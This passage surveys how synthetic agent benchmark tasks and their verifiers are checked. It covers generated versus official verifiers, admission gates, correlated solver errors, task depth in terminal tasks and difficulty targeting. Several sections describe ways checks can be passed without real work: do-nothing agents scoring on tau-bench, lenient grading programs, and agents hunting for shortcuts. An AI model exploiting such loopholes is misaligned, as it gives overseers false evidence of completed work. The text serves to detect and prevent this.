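The third addition is a set of nine principles for the coding agent to follow when writing a verifier. They include judging outcomes rather than methods, using the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong, and making sure that the finished verifier loads. In one scientific task, an agent must write a program that locates damage on a metal plate from ultrasound signals. The task starts with a placeholder program that always returns the centre of the plate. Plain OpenCode's verifier passed the placeholder because it used only signals from an undamaged plate,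 where any point counted as valid. Veritas's verifier added simulated damage at three known points and rejected the placeholder.

Loose comparisons can let wrong answers pass. In one task, the agent has to predict which positions in each protein sequence have an unnamed feature. Two model vendors' coding agents built verifiers around their own guesses at the answer, and both vendors' verifiers rejected the only correct attempt. Veritas's verifiers accepted it because they checked little more than the format and whether each position held the amino acid cysteine. An agent that listed every cysteine would presumably pass too. None of the six wrong attempts in the experiment did that, so the results do not reflect this weakness.

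### Agreement with official verdicts

Zhang and colleagues scored the generated verifiers on attempts of known quality. On τ²-bench, they used an agent's run, the same run without its last change to the database, and an empty run. On SWE-bench Verified, they used the developers' fix, the fix with one added line missing, and an empty fix. On Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, a similar benchmark of scientific computing, they ran the reference script in full, cut it short, or left it out. They also damaged single output files, for example by deleting a record or multiplying a number by 1.1.

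An alteration does not always make an attempt wrong, since the missing line might only print a message. So the official verifier graded every attempt, and the researchers settled unexpected verdicts by hand. They dropped wrong attempts that the official verifier had accepted, as well as tasks that failed several checks, such as whether the reference solution passes. They also dropped half of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks because the environment or the reference solution did not work on their machines.

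The table shows kappa for verifiers written by Veritas and by seven ordinary coding agents, all using the model GLM-5.2.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Attempts | Ordinary coding agents | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 58 | 166 | 0.164 to 0.726 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 435 | 0.396 to 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 189 | −0.043 to 0.387 | 0.465 |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 39 | 219 | −0.201 to 0.474 | 0.548 |

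This version of kappa counts a missing verdict as a wrong one. A coding agent called pi had the highest kappa, 0.671, on the Terminal-Bench attempts that its verifiers graded. But its verifiers gave no verdict on 67 of the 189 attempts, and counting those as wrong reduced its kappa to 0.048.

Veritas's kappa was only 0.03 to 0.08 higher than that of the best ordinary coding agent. Zhang and colleagues ran each of these configurations once, and when they repeated two others on τ²-bench, kappa changed by 0.04 and 0.08. They had also developed Veritas on the τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks, so the other two benchmarks are the fairer test. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's Codex did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks where both produced enough verifiers to compare. The results are stronger evidence that a model's instructions and tools matter a great deal, since the same model scored anywhere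 from 0.164 to 0.726 on τ²-bench.

Giving the coding agent more information did not always improve its verifiers. When Veritas kept the evidence header and the rule library but lost the authoring principles, its kappa on τ²-bench fell to 0.250, well below plain OpenCode's 0.563. The coding agent wrote more checks, and these rejected more correct attempts.

### Why generated verifiers reject correct work

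On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's verifiers rejected 97 percent of the attempts that did nothing and 89 percent of the other wrong attempts, but they accepted only 45 percent of the reference solutions. Part of the reason is that a correct attempt usually has to pass every check, while a wrong one is rejected if it fails any of them. If a verifier has seven checks and each independently fails 5 percent of correct attempts, the verifier will reject 30 percent of correct attempts (1 − 0.95⁷).

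Programming errors in a verifier also tend to produce a fail. The darktable checks treated a failed database query as a failure by the agent, and for τ²-bench verifiers, the coding agent is instructed to return a fail if an expected field is missing.

False acceptances are also easier to test for than false rejections. The environment's starting state can serve as a wrong attempt, because the task has not been done yet. Veritas runs each verifier on that state and has the coding agent rewrite any that pass it. It has no correct attempt to use in a similar test for verifiers that reject everything.

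A coding agent can write correct attempts to test a verifier, but those attempts may share the agent's assumptions. Yin and colleagues examined 16 generated verifiers that had together rejected 119 correct attempts. For eight of them, the coding agent had tested only the kind of solution its checks allowed, and five of those eight rejected other ways of representing the answer that the task permitted. The other eight had never accepted a correct solution in testing, and some of these treated permitted tool calls as violations. Yin and colleagues chose the 16 to explain failures they had already seen, so the counts don't show how common each cause is.

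People can supply the missing correct attempts. For *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of work with engineering software, task authors use the written requirements to label alternative solutions and defective submissions before anyone runs the verifier. A second person reviews the labels. In an audit, the verifiers accepted every alternative solution, including 40 for tasks that use the simulation programs Abaqus or ANSYS, and rejected all 42 defective submissions. But the defective submissions were easy to reject because they were either empty or reported results without the required files.

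Generated verifiers can also accept answers they should reject. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) generates research questions for training agents. For each question with a checkable answer, one model arranges the requirements in a tree and another writes a program that checks an answer against them. People reviewed 110 judgments by these programs and agreed with 108. The other two were false acceptances.

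Filtering probably explains part of this result. Xie and colleagues added a question of this kind to their main training set only if an agent's answer received full marks, which removes any verifier that rejects every answer. In an earlier sample of 50 programs, two did not run and six contained errors, such as requirements that were not in the question. In a sample of 100 questions from the filtered set, only three programs failed to match their requirements.

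Two errors in 110 is a low rate, though with a sample this small the true rate could be as high as 6 percent. It is also weak evidence of how the programs treat wrong answers. If only ten of the 110 answers were wrong, for example, the programs accepted a fifth of them.

### When the official verifier is wrong

Zhang and colleagues also audited the official verifiers of six benchmarks. One of these, Agents' Last Exam, has a separate grading program for each task. A model read the programs for 82 tasks and reported 723 suspected defects. A second model tried to refute each report and failed to refute 158. The researchers then tested 70 of these by running a counterexample through the real grading program. They confirmed 36, which affected 27 of the 82 tasks.

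That is a minimum, because 31 of the 70 tests were inconclusive. In those, even the reference solution did not get full marks on the researchers' machines, so a low score for the counterexample would have proved nothing.

Most of the surviving reports (91) concerned programs that were too lenient, while 29 concerned programs that were too strict. In one task, the agent had to process customer transactions, and the program gave full marks even when every transaction belonged to "unknown customer". Another program checked the text of a statistical script for certain patterns, and passed an attempt whose survival times were random numbers.

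The other benchmarks had similar problems. In DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with hand-written checks, the checks for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the developers' fix even with one section removed. MCP-Atlas uses a model to grade answers, and the model changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when it graded the same answer twice.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that generated verifiers tend to be too strict and official ones too lenient. The difference is real on these benchmarks, but part of it comes from how people build and select official verifiers. Builders can normally test theirs on a reference solution, and the researchers excluded tasks where the official verifier rejected that solution. The generated verifiers were neither tested nor filtered this way.

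Errors in official verifiers also affect the kappa values for generated ones. Suppose 50 of 100 attempts are correct, and the official verifier passes all 50 along with five wrong ones. A perfect generated verifier would disagree with it on those five attempts and get a kappa of 0.90, while one that made the same five mistakes would get 1.00. A generated verifier could easily repeat official errors on public benchmarks, because the model that wrote it may have seen the official tests in training.

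Removing attempts that the official verifier wrongly accepted reduces this problem, but only for mistakes that somebody finds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test attempts were mostly artificial and that real attempts may be harder to grade. Builders also change official verifiers after release, as Dan and colleagues did in SWE-Bench Pro V2, so a verifier judged by its agreement with an older version can get credit for repeating a mistake the builders have since corrected.

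The alternative is to compare each verdict with a person's, as both Wei and colleagues and Lv and colleagues did. That takes more labour, and people do not always agree either. When pairs of reviewers independently checked the same tasks on Chae and colleagues' recreated websites, the average kappa between them was 0.61. When a generated verifier and an official one disagree, it is therefore best for someone to investigate, starting from the task's written requirements.

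## Testing a generated task before admitting it

A generated task can have defects that are hard to spot by reading it. The reference solution may need a file left over from the session in which a model wrote it, or the verifier may pass an untouched environment. Builders look for such defects with gates, tests that a task must pass before it enters the benchmark. They usually run the gates that need the fewest resources first, because a task that fails one of those doesn't need the more demanding tests.

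| Gate, in rough order of cost | Defects it can catch | Defects it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution passes from a clean start | Missing files, broken software, a verifier that rejects its own answer | A mistake shared by the solution and the verifier |
| An empty attempt fails | A goal already met at the start, a verifier that passes everything | A verifier that accepts half-finished work |
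| A damaged or partial solution fails | Requirements that the verifier ignores | Kinds of wrong work that nobody tried |
| Repeated runs give the same verdict | Random data, timing problems, unstable grading | A verdict that is wrong every time |
| Independent solvers reach the stored answer | Wrong answers, impossible goals, missing information | Mistakes that the solvers share with the author |
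| A reviewer finds the instruction sufficient | Ambiguity, unstated requirements | Whatever the reviewer overlooks |

Human reviewers are the most expensive. Having a model review an instruction costs less than several solver runs, so some pipelines do this review before the solver runs.

### Gates that need only scripts

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long chains of requests to web services, runs three tests on each subtask before any model attempts it, none of which requires a language model. The reference solution must pass, a blank attempt must fail, and an attempt in which the system has corrupted the evidence for each check must also fail.

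The generator builds each subtask on whatever the previous ones left behind, so a later step might work only because of a file that the final task doesn't include. To catch this, the system also replays the whole solution from a clean start. Where one subtask depends on another, it then requires the last part of the solution to fail when run alone. If that part passed, an agent could skip the earlier work, and the task would be shorter than it looked.

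Even a test as simple as the empty attempt would have exposed a flaw in τ-bench. The do-nothing agent passed 38 percent of its airline tasks, compared with 35 percent for an agent running GPT-4o, and Zhu and colleagues found that it also passed 6 percent of the retail tasks. It passed tasks in which the right response was to refuse the customer's request. WebArena had a similar flaw in tasks whose correct answer is "N/A", because the model that graded them accepted an empty reply.

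Running an empty attempt on the 50 airline tasks would have flagged 19 of them. If those 19 were deleted, the benchmark would no longer test whether an agent refuses improper requests, so it would be better to require the agent to tell the customer that the request is not allowed. Zhang and colleagues found 23 tasks in τ²-bench where an agent that did nothing still got full marks because the verifier didn't check the agent's messages for any information.

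A verifier that rejects an empty attempt may still accept work that is nearly right. In the tests for Veritas, 89 verifiers rejected the empty attempt and every near miss, while another 33 rejected the empty attempt but accepted at least one near miss. Testing verifiers on deliberately broken solutions can expose this weakness if the errors resemble mistakes agents really make. Huang and colleagues replay tasks with a key step removed, but they do so after accepting the tasks, to measure how often the checks detect the omission.

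Repeating these runs can reveal unstable tasks. For its command-line tasks, the AI company Reflection required the reference solution to get full marks in all five runs and a script that does nothing to get zero in all five, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Five runs will catch a badly unstable task but may miss a mildly unstable one. If a verifier wrongly fails one correct run in ten, the reference solution will still pass all five 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). Zhang and colleagues excluded two SymPy tasks from SWE-bench Verified because the verdicts on them changed between repeats.

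All of these gates ignore the instruction, so a task could pass every one of them with another task's instruction attached.

### Solvers and reviewers

A solver has to work from the instruction, so its success is evidence that the instruction contains enough information. *APIFlow-Bench* has a model attempt each subtask ten times, using the same software that later scores the benchmark, and admits the subtask if at least three attempts succeed. It uses a weaker model than the one that generated the tasks, because a model as strong as the generator passed too many of them.

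Reflection had models review its software tasks on three questions: whether the visible material determines every tested requirement, whether the tests enforce the requested behaviour, and whether trivial or incomplete work could pass. The reviewing model did not see the reference solution, because it could have made an unclear instruction seem clear. Reflection ran three separate calls for each question and rejected a task after a single negative judgment.

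Such a strict rule removes many sound tasks if the reviewer is even slightly unreliable. If each of nine calls wrongly objected to 5 percent of sound tasks, and the errors were independent, the review would reject 37 percent of them (1 − 0.95⁹). Repeated calls to one model tend to make the same errors, so the real loss would probably be smaller.

*AutoDataBench* (2026), which measures how well agents write training tasks, takes the opposite approach. A serious defect counts only if the reviewing model cites evidence for it from a particular file and line or field. This protects sound tasks, but missing information is harder to point to than a faulty line of code. The stricter approach described above suits a benchmark whose builders can easily generate replacements, as long as the reviewer doesn't object mainly to unusual tasks.

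Reflection also used agents that could run code. One looked for ambiguity by writing a different solution that fitted the instruction and checking whether the verifier rejected it. A rejected solution is much better evidence than an opinion about the wording, because anyone can inspect it. Reflection also had agents search for ways to pass without doing the work, and discarded the tasks where they succeeded.

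### How three pipelines combine the gates

*Agent-World* relies mainly on requiring an agent to succeed in at least two of five runs. For tasks built from a sequence of tool calls, the agent must reach a consistent answer twice, and for the others, it must pass a generated checking program twice. The checking-program rule tolerates a lot of disagreement. If two runs passed and the other three all reached the same different answer, the system would keep the task without investigating the disagreement.

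Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model in the Wild*, require much more agreement. Their tasks combine web pages, command-line work and other services on a simulated personal computer. Six agents, drawn from 18 combinations of three models and six agent programs, attempt each task, and half of the agents receive a hint. Three judges grade every run: the generated verifier, a language model that reads the record of the run, and an agent that inspects the computer before and after. All three must give the same verdict on all six runs.

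The verifier must also return a fail when run on the untouched computer, and at least one of the six runs must succeed. In a further test, the system reverses the verdict, presents the reversed version to the judging agent as the original, and asks it to investigate again. The task passes only if the agent returns to the actual original verdict. This catches judges that accept whatever they are told, though a judge that keeps returning the same wrong verdict will also pass.

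In one accepted task, the agent must choose a surge protector for a rack of equipment. Two products have identical listed specifications, and the correct one has a white body and a digital display in its photograph. The three judges agreed on all six runs, but only one run succeeded, and the agent had a hint in that run. Their agreement is therefore decent evidence that the verifier rejects failures, but much weaker evidence that it accepts the various ways of succeeding.

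The judges are not fully independent either, because GLM-5.2 both generated the tasks and powered the judging agent. In a later check of 100 runs, the verifiers agreed with the majority of a panel of judging agents on 95. That panel included models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the result more convincing, but no person graded the runs.

Wang and colleagues tested the gates by leaving out one at a time and training a small model on the resulting tasks. With all the gates, the model averaged 31.9 percent on four benchmarks, compared with 22.3 percent before training. Without the rule that judges must agree, it averaged 22.6 percent, and without the empty-attempt gate, 24.1 percent. The drop without the empty-attempt gate is hard to explain, because that gate led to only 0.05 revisions per task, compared with 1.09 for disagreement among judges. Variation between training runs may account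 for some of the drop. Better training results also don't prove that the tasks would give correct verdicts in a benchmark.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SKT*, generate tasks that should require a particular "skill", a package of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. They test four things in order:

1. The files are complete, the visible ones don't copy the answer, and the reference solution gets full marks in a clean workspace.
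2. A model finds that the instruction specifies the result clearly and that the necessary information is available.
3. An agent scores higher with the skill than without it.
4. An agent with the skill gets full marks in fewer than three of five runs, so the task isn't too easy.

If a task fails, a model repairs it and the tests start again from the beginning, because a repair can break something that worked before.

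Comparing runs with and without the skill tests task validity, which the other gates mostly don't check, by removing tasks that agents can do equally well without the skill. But a single pair of runs is a noisy test. Suppose that scores are all or nothing and the agent succeeds half the time with or without the skill. The system will still keep the task 25 percent of the time, because the agent will happen to succeed with the skill and fail without it. If the skill instead raises the success rate from 30 to 70 percent, the system will keep the task only 49 percent of the time (a 0.7 chance of success with the skill × a 0.7 chance of failure without it). Running several pairs per task would separate the two cases better.

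Tan and colleagues also trained a model on tasks and solutions made without any checks or repairs. Its average score fell on all four benchmarks, while training on checked data raised all four. The gap between the two models ranged from 12 to 25 points. This is good evidence that unchecked synthesis produces a lot of bad material, but the checked data had also passed a separate filter on the agents' solutions, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the checks on tasks.

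### How accurate is a solvability check?

Few teams have measured how many bad tasks a check lets through. Keren and colleagues did so for the last check in TASTE, in which an agent must complete the task given a shuffled, partly masked list of the correct tool calls.

They needed tasks already known to be valid or invalid, so they compared the original τ²-bench tasks with the corrected versions in τ-Bench-Verified. They counted a task as valid if the correctors had left it unchanged, and as invalid if the correctors had changed an action or substantially rewritten the instruction. They excluded tasks with only minor fixes. This left 50 airline tasks, 8 of them invalid, and 86 retail tasks, 9 of them invalid.

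Precision is the share of admitted tasks that are valid, and recall is the share of valid tasks that the check admits. In the airline tasks, precision was 1.0 and recall was 0.75. In the retail tasks, precision was 0.97 and recall was 0.83, which implies roughly these counts:

| Retail tasks | Valid | Invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent succeeds, so the check admits the task | 64 | 2 | 66 |
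| Agent fails, so the check rejects the task | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 77 | 9 | 86 |

The counts support a weaker claim than Keren and colleagues' conclusion that a task that passes is "almost certainly valid". Admitting every retail task without a check would already have given a precision of 0.90, because most of the tasks were valid. The check admitted about 2 of the 9 invalid tasks, or 22 percent.

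The check admitted none of the 8 invalid airline tasks, which looks better, but the sample is small. If the check's true rate of admitting invalid tasks were 31 percent, it would still admit none of eight about 5 percent of the time (0.69⁸), so 31 percent is a rough upper limit on that rate. The corresponding limit for the retail tasks is about 55 percent.

Precision also depends on how many of the candidates are bad. People wrote the tasks in this test, and only about one in eight was invalid. Newly generated tasks could easily be worse. If half of the candidates were invalid and the check performed as it did on the retail tasks, it would admit 83 percent of the valid half and 22 percent of the invalid half. Precision would then be

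0.83 / (0.83 + 0.22) ≈ 0.79,

so about one admitted task in five would be defective.

The correctors may also have missed some defects, so a few tasks labeled valid may not be. The hints could make the check too lenient. If the stored solution cancels a booking that the policy protects, the list of calls will include that cancellation, and an agent may follow the list and break the policy. A solver without hints would be more likely to refuse, and its failure would expose the mistake.

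A second check can help a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. If half of the candidates are invalid, requiring tasks to pass two independent checks, each with the retail error rates, would raise precision from 0.79 to about 0.93 but admit only 69 percent of the valid tasks. If the second check admitted exactly the same tasks as the first, precision would stay at 0.79.

### When models agree on a wrong answer

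Agreement between solvers is good evidence that an answer is correct only if the solvers are unlikely to make the same mistake. Three solvers that are each wrong on 20 percent of tasks would all be wrong on 0.8 percent if their errors were independent, but on 20 percent if they failed on the same tasks.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term "shared-error floor" for the chance that every model gives the same wrong answer. No rule based on agreement can detect these cases, because they look exactly like unanimous correct answers.

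Models often make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but there was no way to tell from the vote which model to trust.

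An agent task has many more possible wrong results than a question with only a few answer options, so two agents that make unrelated mistakes will rarely end up with the same database. But agents that misread an instruction in the same way can produce the same wrong database, and this kind of error is the most likely to match a stored solution written by a similar model.

The effect on a benchmark can be large. Suppose that 15 percent of the stored answers are wrong and that a solver reproduces 80 percent of the right ones. If it also reproduces 5 percent of the wrong ones, about 1 percent of the admitted tasks will have wrong answers. If it reproduces 60 percent of the wrong ones, that share rises to about 12 percent, only slightly below the 15 percent before the gate.

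Using models from different companies may do little to reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, across three datasets, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models as judges of other models' answers, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Correlated Errors* also found that more accurate models shared more errors, so stronger solvers will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to find by comparing the solvers' answers.

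### What remained after double verification

*X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) generated programming problems, solutions and tests for training, with no stored answers to check them against. First, it ran several models' solutions to each problem on the same inputs and took the most common output as the expected one. It then split the tests in half, chose the solution that did best on one half, giving more weight to larger inputs, and kept that solution only if it also did best on the other half.

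Both halves take their expected outputs from the same vote, so the second step is not an independent confirmation. A solution that makes the same mistake as the majority will do well on both.

Wu and colleagues first tried the method on 500 real problems with known answers. With eight solutions per problem, the vote produced the right output for 94.7 percent of the tests. Doubling the solutions to 16 raised this only to 95.1 percent, which suggests that the remaining errors were mostly shared across solutions. The selected solutions passed 92 percent of the true tests on average, but only 85 percent of the solutions passed every test. The 85 percent figure matters more for a reference solution, since one wrong output makes a program incorrect.

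Mixing models helped somewhat. In a separate comparison, four solutions from DeepSeek's R1 gave 89.9 percent correct outputs, while two from R1 and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 gave 92.6 percent. The mix removed about a quarter of the errors. Using eight solutions, four from each model, added only another 0.4 points.

People then examined 150 randomly chosen synthetic tasks. They judged 90 percent well defined, but 12.7 percent of the reference solutions were still wrong after both verification steps. Given the sample size, the true rate could be from about 8 to 19 percent. The share of wrong test outputs was also 12.7 percent.

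Ninety-four percent of the wrong outputs came from problems that asked for a function without specifying how a program should read input or print a result. The tests for these problems had empty expected outputs, presumably because the candidate programs defined the function, printed nothing and so agreed unanimously on an empty answer. Adding more such programs to the vote would have made the wrong result look even more certain.

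Once people had found the pattern, a simple rule could detect it, and Wu and colleagues added a filter that rejects tests with this fault. If the filter catches every case, the share of wrong outputs should fall from 12.7 percent to below 1 percent. But it targets wrong test outputs, and the team did not report a second audit of the reference solutions, so it is not known how far their 12.7 percent error rate has fallen. Reading 150 tasks was still more useful than doubling the number of solutions, because it revealed a fault that the vote could not detect.

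### Sound tasks that solvers cannot complete

Checks that require a solver to succeed also remove sound tasks that are too hard for the solver. Wu and colleagues discarded about 36.9 percent of their problems because GPT-5 failed every test for them. They reason that a problem is probably ambiguous or incomplete if such a capable model can't pass any of its tests. This is plausible, since a nearly correct program usually passes a few tests. But the expected outputs were chosen by a vote among weaker models, so some may be wrong, and GPT-5 may have failed those tests by answering correctly.

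The table shows how often three of the solver rules would keep a sound task, assuming every run has the same chance of success.

| Chance of success in one run | At least 1 of 6 (Wang and colleagues) | At least 2 of 5 (*Agent-World*) | At least 3 of 10 (*APIFlow-Bench*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 47% | 8% | 7% |
| 30% | 88% | 47% | 62% |
| 50% | 98% | 81% | 95% |

Discarding hard tasks harms training data less than it harms a benchmark, because a model learns little from a task it never solves. A benchmark needs some tasks that current agents fail, or it will soon stop distinguishing between new models. The *Agent-World* rule would discard about 92 percent of sound tasks that its solver completes one time in ten.

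Loosening the rule brings back defective tasks along with hard ones, because both have low success rates. *APIFlow-Bench* reports that requirements an agent could not discover reduced the solver's success rate to zero. Reflection discarded tasks that a strong model failed repeatedly, but conceded that repeated failure "does not prove that a task is ill-specified or impossible".

Hints partly get around this problem. In Wang and colleagues' runs, agents succeeded 21.3 percent of the time without a hint and 45.6 percent with one. The surge-protector task passed the gate only because of a hinted run. A hinted run can show that a task is solvable, but the hint may also supply information that should have been in the instruction.

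Wrong answers can help separate hard tasks from defective ones. Reflection had a model solve each of its science questions several times, then reviewed the question, the stored answer and the attempts together. If several attempts agreed on a different answer, the stored one was suspect. If a rejected answer was defensible under another reading, the question was ambiguous. If equivalent answers got different grades, the grading was unstable. Zhu and colleagues similarly recommend inspecting surprising results in trial runs, such as easy tasks that every agent fails. A failed task that shows none of these signs may just be hard, and a person should look at it before the builders discard it.

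## Setting difficulty and checking what the generated set measures

A task with a clear instruction, a correct answer and a reliable verifier can still reveal little about the agents that attempt it. It may be so easy that every agent passes. It may repeat another task under different names, so its result adds almost nothing. Agents may also fail it for reasons unrelated to the ability the builders wanted to measure.

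People and agents don't always find the same tasks hard. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents did poorly on 76 percent of the tasks people expected to be hard, but also on 44 percent of those they expected to be easy, because the agents had trouble with what they had to see and do on the screen. That is a fair reason to fail a benchmark of computer use, but in an accounting benchmark that happened to use a spreadsheet program, it would make an agent look worse at accounting than it is.

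### Work and depth

Builders of command-line tasks usually report a task's length as the number of turns an agent took to finish it. A turn is one reply, which can contain a single command or a long script. Huang and colleagues point out that this number depends heavily on the agent's habits, since one agent may check the result of every command while another runs them all at once. They instead measure length with two quantities from parallel computing.

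The work of a task is the number of operations an agent needs if it already knows the state of the environment. Its depth is the number of turns that must happen one after another because the agent can't choose its next commands until it has read the output of the last ones. Renaming 200 files by a fixed rule takes a lot of work but has a depth of 1, because one script can do it. Repairing a mail server may take only five commands, but if each repair uncovers an error that nobody could have predicted, the depth is about five.

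In symbols,

depth = min over π of [max over *e* of *n*(π, *e*)],

where π is a strategy for choosing commands, *e* is a possible starting state, and *n* is the number of turns the strategy needs from that state. The possible states differ only in details that the instruction leaves open, such as software versions and default settings. The maximum is there because an agent that happened to know the exact state could write nearly every command in advance, and almost every task would then have a depth of 1.

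Nobody can try every strategy, so Huang and colleagues estimate depth by experiment. They tell an agent how many turns it has, stop it when it has used them, and record the smallest limit under which it passes. The limits are 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 turns, with up to two attempts at each. They use two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and take the lower result. They estimate work by the number of lines in the reference solution.

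The method would overestimate depth if a model couldn't combine commands when told to. On test tasks that a script could finish, both models passed all 12 runs within three turns, while an older DeepSeek model passed none. The team also built a six-step control task in which the agent needed each answer to decrypt the next step. No model finished it in three turns.

### The audit of 734 terminal tasks

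In November 2026, Huang and colleagues published an audit of 734 tasks from four synthetic datasets and two human-curated ones. With no limit on turns, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 401 of them, and only these have a depth estimate. The last row of the table describes the team's new tasks.

| Dataset | Origin | Solved tasks | Median turns without a limit | Median depth | Depth of 5 or more | Median work, in lines |
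|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | Synthetic | 94 | 5 | 1 | 0% | 58 |
| FACET | Synthetic | 53 | 7 | 2 | 8% | 204 |
| SETA | Synthetic | 91 | 5 | 1 | 2% | 25 |
| RST | Synthetic | 58 | 7 | 2 | 21% | 119 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | People wrote the tasks | 37 | 8 | 1 | 11% | 44 |
| TerminalWorld-Verified | Recordings, reviewed by people | 68 | 9 | 1 | 10% | 11 |
| New tasks | Synthetic, in segments | 54 | 45 | 40 | 100% | 315 |

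Of the 296 solved tasks in the four existing synthetic datasets, 278 (94 percent) needed no more than three turns. In TMax and SETA, nearly nine in ten needed only one turn, so the model wrote every command before seeing any output. TMax had reported an average of 16.3 turns.

On tasks with a depth of 1, the model wrote about twice as much text when it had only one turn as it did without a limit. Across all solved tasks, it ran about the same number of commands with or without a tight limit. Under the limit, it was reasoning about what the environment probably contained instead of looking. Shallow tasks therefore still test a skill, but many of these datasets were supposed to test how a model responds to what happens during a long job.

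The human-curated tasks were hardly any deeper than the synthetic ones. About 90 percent of them needed no more than three turns, compared with 94 percent of the synthetic tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. They also involved less work, with a median of 17 lines compared with 68. Terminal-Bench 2.0 and TerminalWorld-Verified had nearly the same share of deep tasks, even though people wrote the tasks in the first from scratch and adapted those in the second from recordings. On the few deep tasks in these two sets, agents spent turns recovering from misleading version defaults, old command formats and truncated files, and reading long outputs. They also spent turns waiting for slow commands, which adds to the measured depth without testing much.

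People judged difficulty better than models did. The people who wrote the Terminal-Bench tasks rated each one easy, medium or hard, and their ratings had a correlation of −0.46 with the share of agents that passed. The labels that models set while generating the synthetic tasks had correlations of only −0.07 to −0.11. Asking a model for a "hard" task therefore does little to ensure that agents will find it difficult.

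Depth was a better guide to difficulty. Among the human-curated tasks, deeper ones had lower pass rates even after the researchers allowed for the amount of work (a correlation of −0.31 across both sets and −0.49 in Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone). Once depth was known, the number of turns an agent took without a limit added no information. The correlation was stronger, at −0.43, on tasks that the model had passed in both of its unlimited runs, which suggests that the pattern did not come from an unreliable model failing hard tasks at limits that were sufficient.

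The audit provides little information about the 333 tasks that the main model did not solve. These include about three quarters of the sampled FACET tasks and 71 percent of the RST tasks, and some may be deep. Runs on the existing datasets averaged only 6 to 13 turns, even with failures included. This is some evidence against there being many deep tasks among the unsolved ones, but an agent can also stop early because it wrongly believes it has finished.

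### Building a task one segment at a time

A model that writes a whole task at once cannot easily make later steps depend on what an agent discovers in earlier ones. Huang and colleagues had a model write each task in three to six segments, inside an environment with real and preferably uncommon software. The model carries out each segment before writing that segment's solution and checks, then starts the next segment from the resulting state.

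Each segment has a key step where the usual method fails in a way that only running the commands reveals. The next segment must use something that exists only after that step. In one task, the agent has to build, package and move a plugin for VPN connections. The fourth segment asks for an archive that people can unpack elsewhere. An ordinary archive unpacks without an error, but the plugin doesn't work in its new location because its files still contain full paths to the old one. The agent has to notice this and rewrite the paths before it can build an installable package.

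The model produced 105 accepted tasks from 136 environments at $1.08 each. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 54 of them, and 44 of those had a depth of at least 40. The environments alone don't explain this depth. For 35 environments, the researchers could also measure an earlier task that used the same software. The new task was deeper in every case, and 34 of the earlier tasks had a depth of 10 or less.

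The agent under evaluation receives one segment at a time, so it must take at least one turn per segment. To see how much this mattered, the team merged the segments of 25 tasks into single instructions. They report that depth did not fall for 17 of the 25, but the model could no longer solve nine of those 17 within the original limit, so merging may have made them harder to pass. The 16 merged tasks that it did solve are better evidence, and of these, eight kept their original depth, seven dropped by one step on the scale of limits, and one dropped by two. Since one step can mean half as many turns, some of the original depth probably came from delivering the segments separately.

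Six models passed between 17 and 47 percent of the new tasks. Of the 90 tasks with results from all six, 29 were not passed by any model. Some of those 29 could be defective, because a task only needs a successful replay of its own solution to be included. When the team removed the key step from the solution, the checks rejected the result in 598 of 604 segments, so they rarely accept work that lacks that step. Nobody tested as thoroughly whether the checks accept alternative correct solutions, and a false rejection becomes much more likely when an attempt has to pass the checks for six segments.

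Agents also failed for reasons unrelated to the key steps. GLM-5.3-Flash broke its own terminal session in 13 percent of its runs, usually by using a setting that closes the session after any error. MiMo-V2.6-Flash ran out of time or turns in 33 percent of its runs. These failures are real weaknesses, but a builder who wanted to measure how well agents respond to surprises would have to count them separately.

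### Can agents hit a chosen difficulty?

Builders usually want to control how often agents pass a task. *AutoDataBench* tests whether agents can control this rate when they write training tasks. It starts from 24 existing tasks, eight each from benchmarks of command-line work, scientific computing and office automation. A target model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempted each task six times. An authoring agent then received one of the tasks with the records of its six attempts, and had 45 minutes to write a new task that would provoke the same kinds of behaviour. Five agents wrote two new tasks per original, or 48 each.

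The score for a new task is

validity × difficulty × coverage.

Validity is 0 if a reviewing model finds any of eight serious defects, such as a verifier that never checks the result or a task that merely changes the names and numbers in the original, and 1 otherwise. Difficulty is 1 if the target model passes the new task in one to four of six attempts, and 0 otherwise. For coverage, another model lists typical behaviours that the target model showed on the original task, such as settling a conflict between two sources by their dates alone. The authoring agent, which never sees this list, gets full marks if the new task provokes at least 60 percent of the behaviours. The builders didn't require 100 percent because, in an early trial, every task that reached it was a copy of the original.

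Multiplying makes the score strict. A valid task with full coverage still scores 0 if the target model passes it every time.

| Authoring agent | Tasks in the difficulty range | Share of those that were valid | Average score | Cost per usable task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 21.3% | 90% | 0.184 | $11.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.3% | 100% | 0.177 | $27.69 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 14.6% | 100% | 0.139 | $10.49 |
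| GLM-5.3 | 21.7% | 90% | 0.130 | $18.69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25.0% | 42% | 0.097 | $4.81 |

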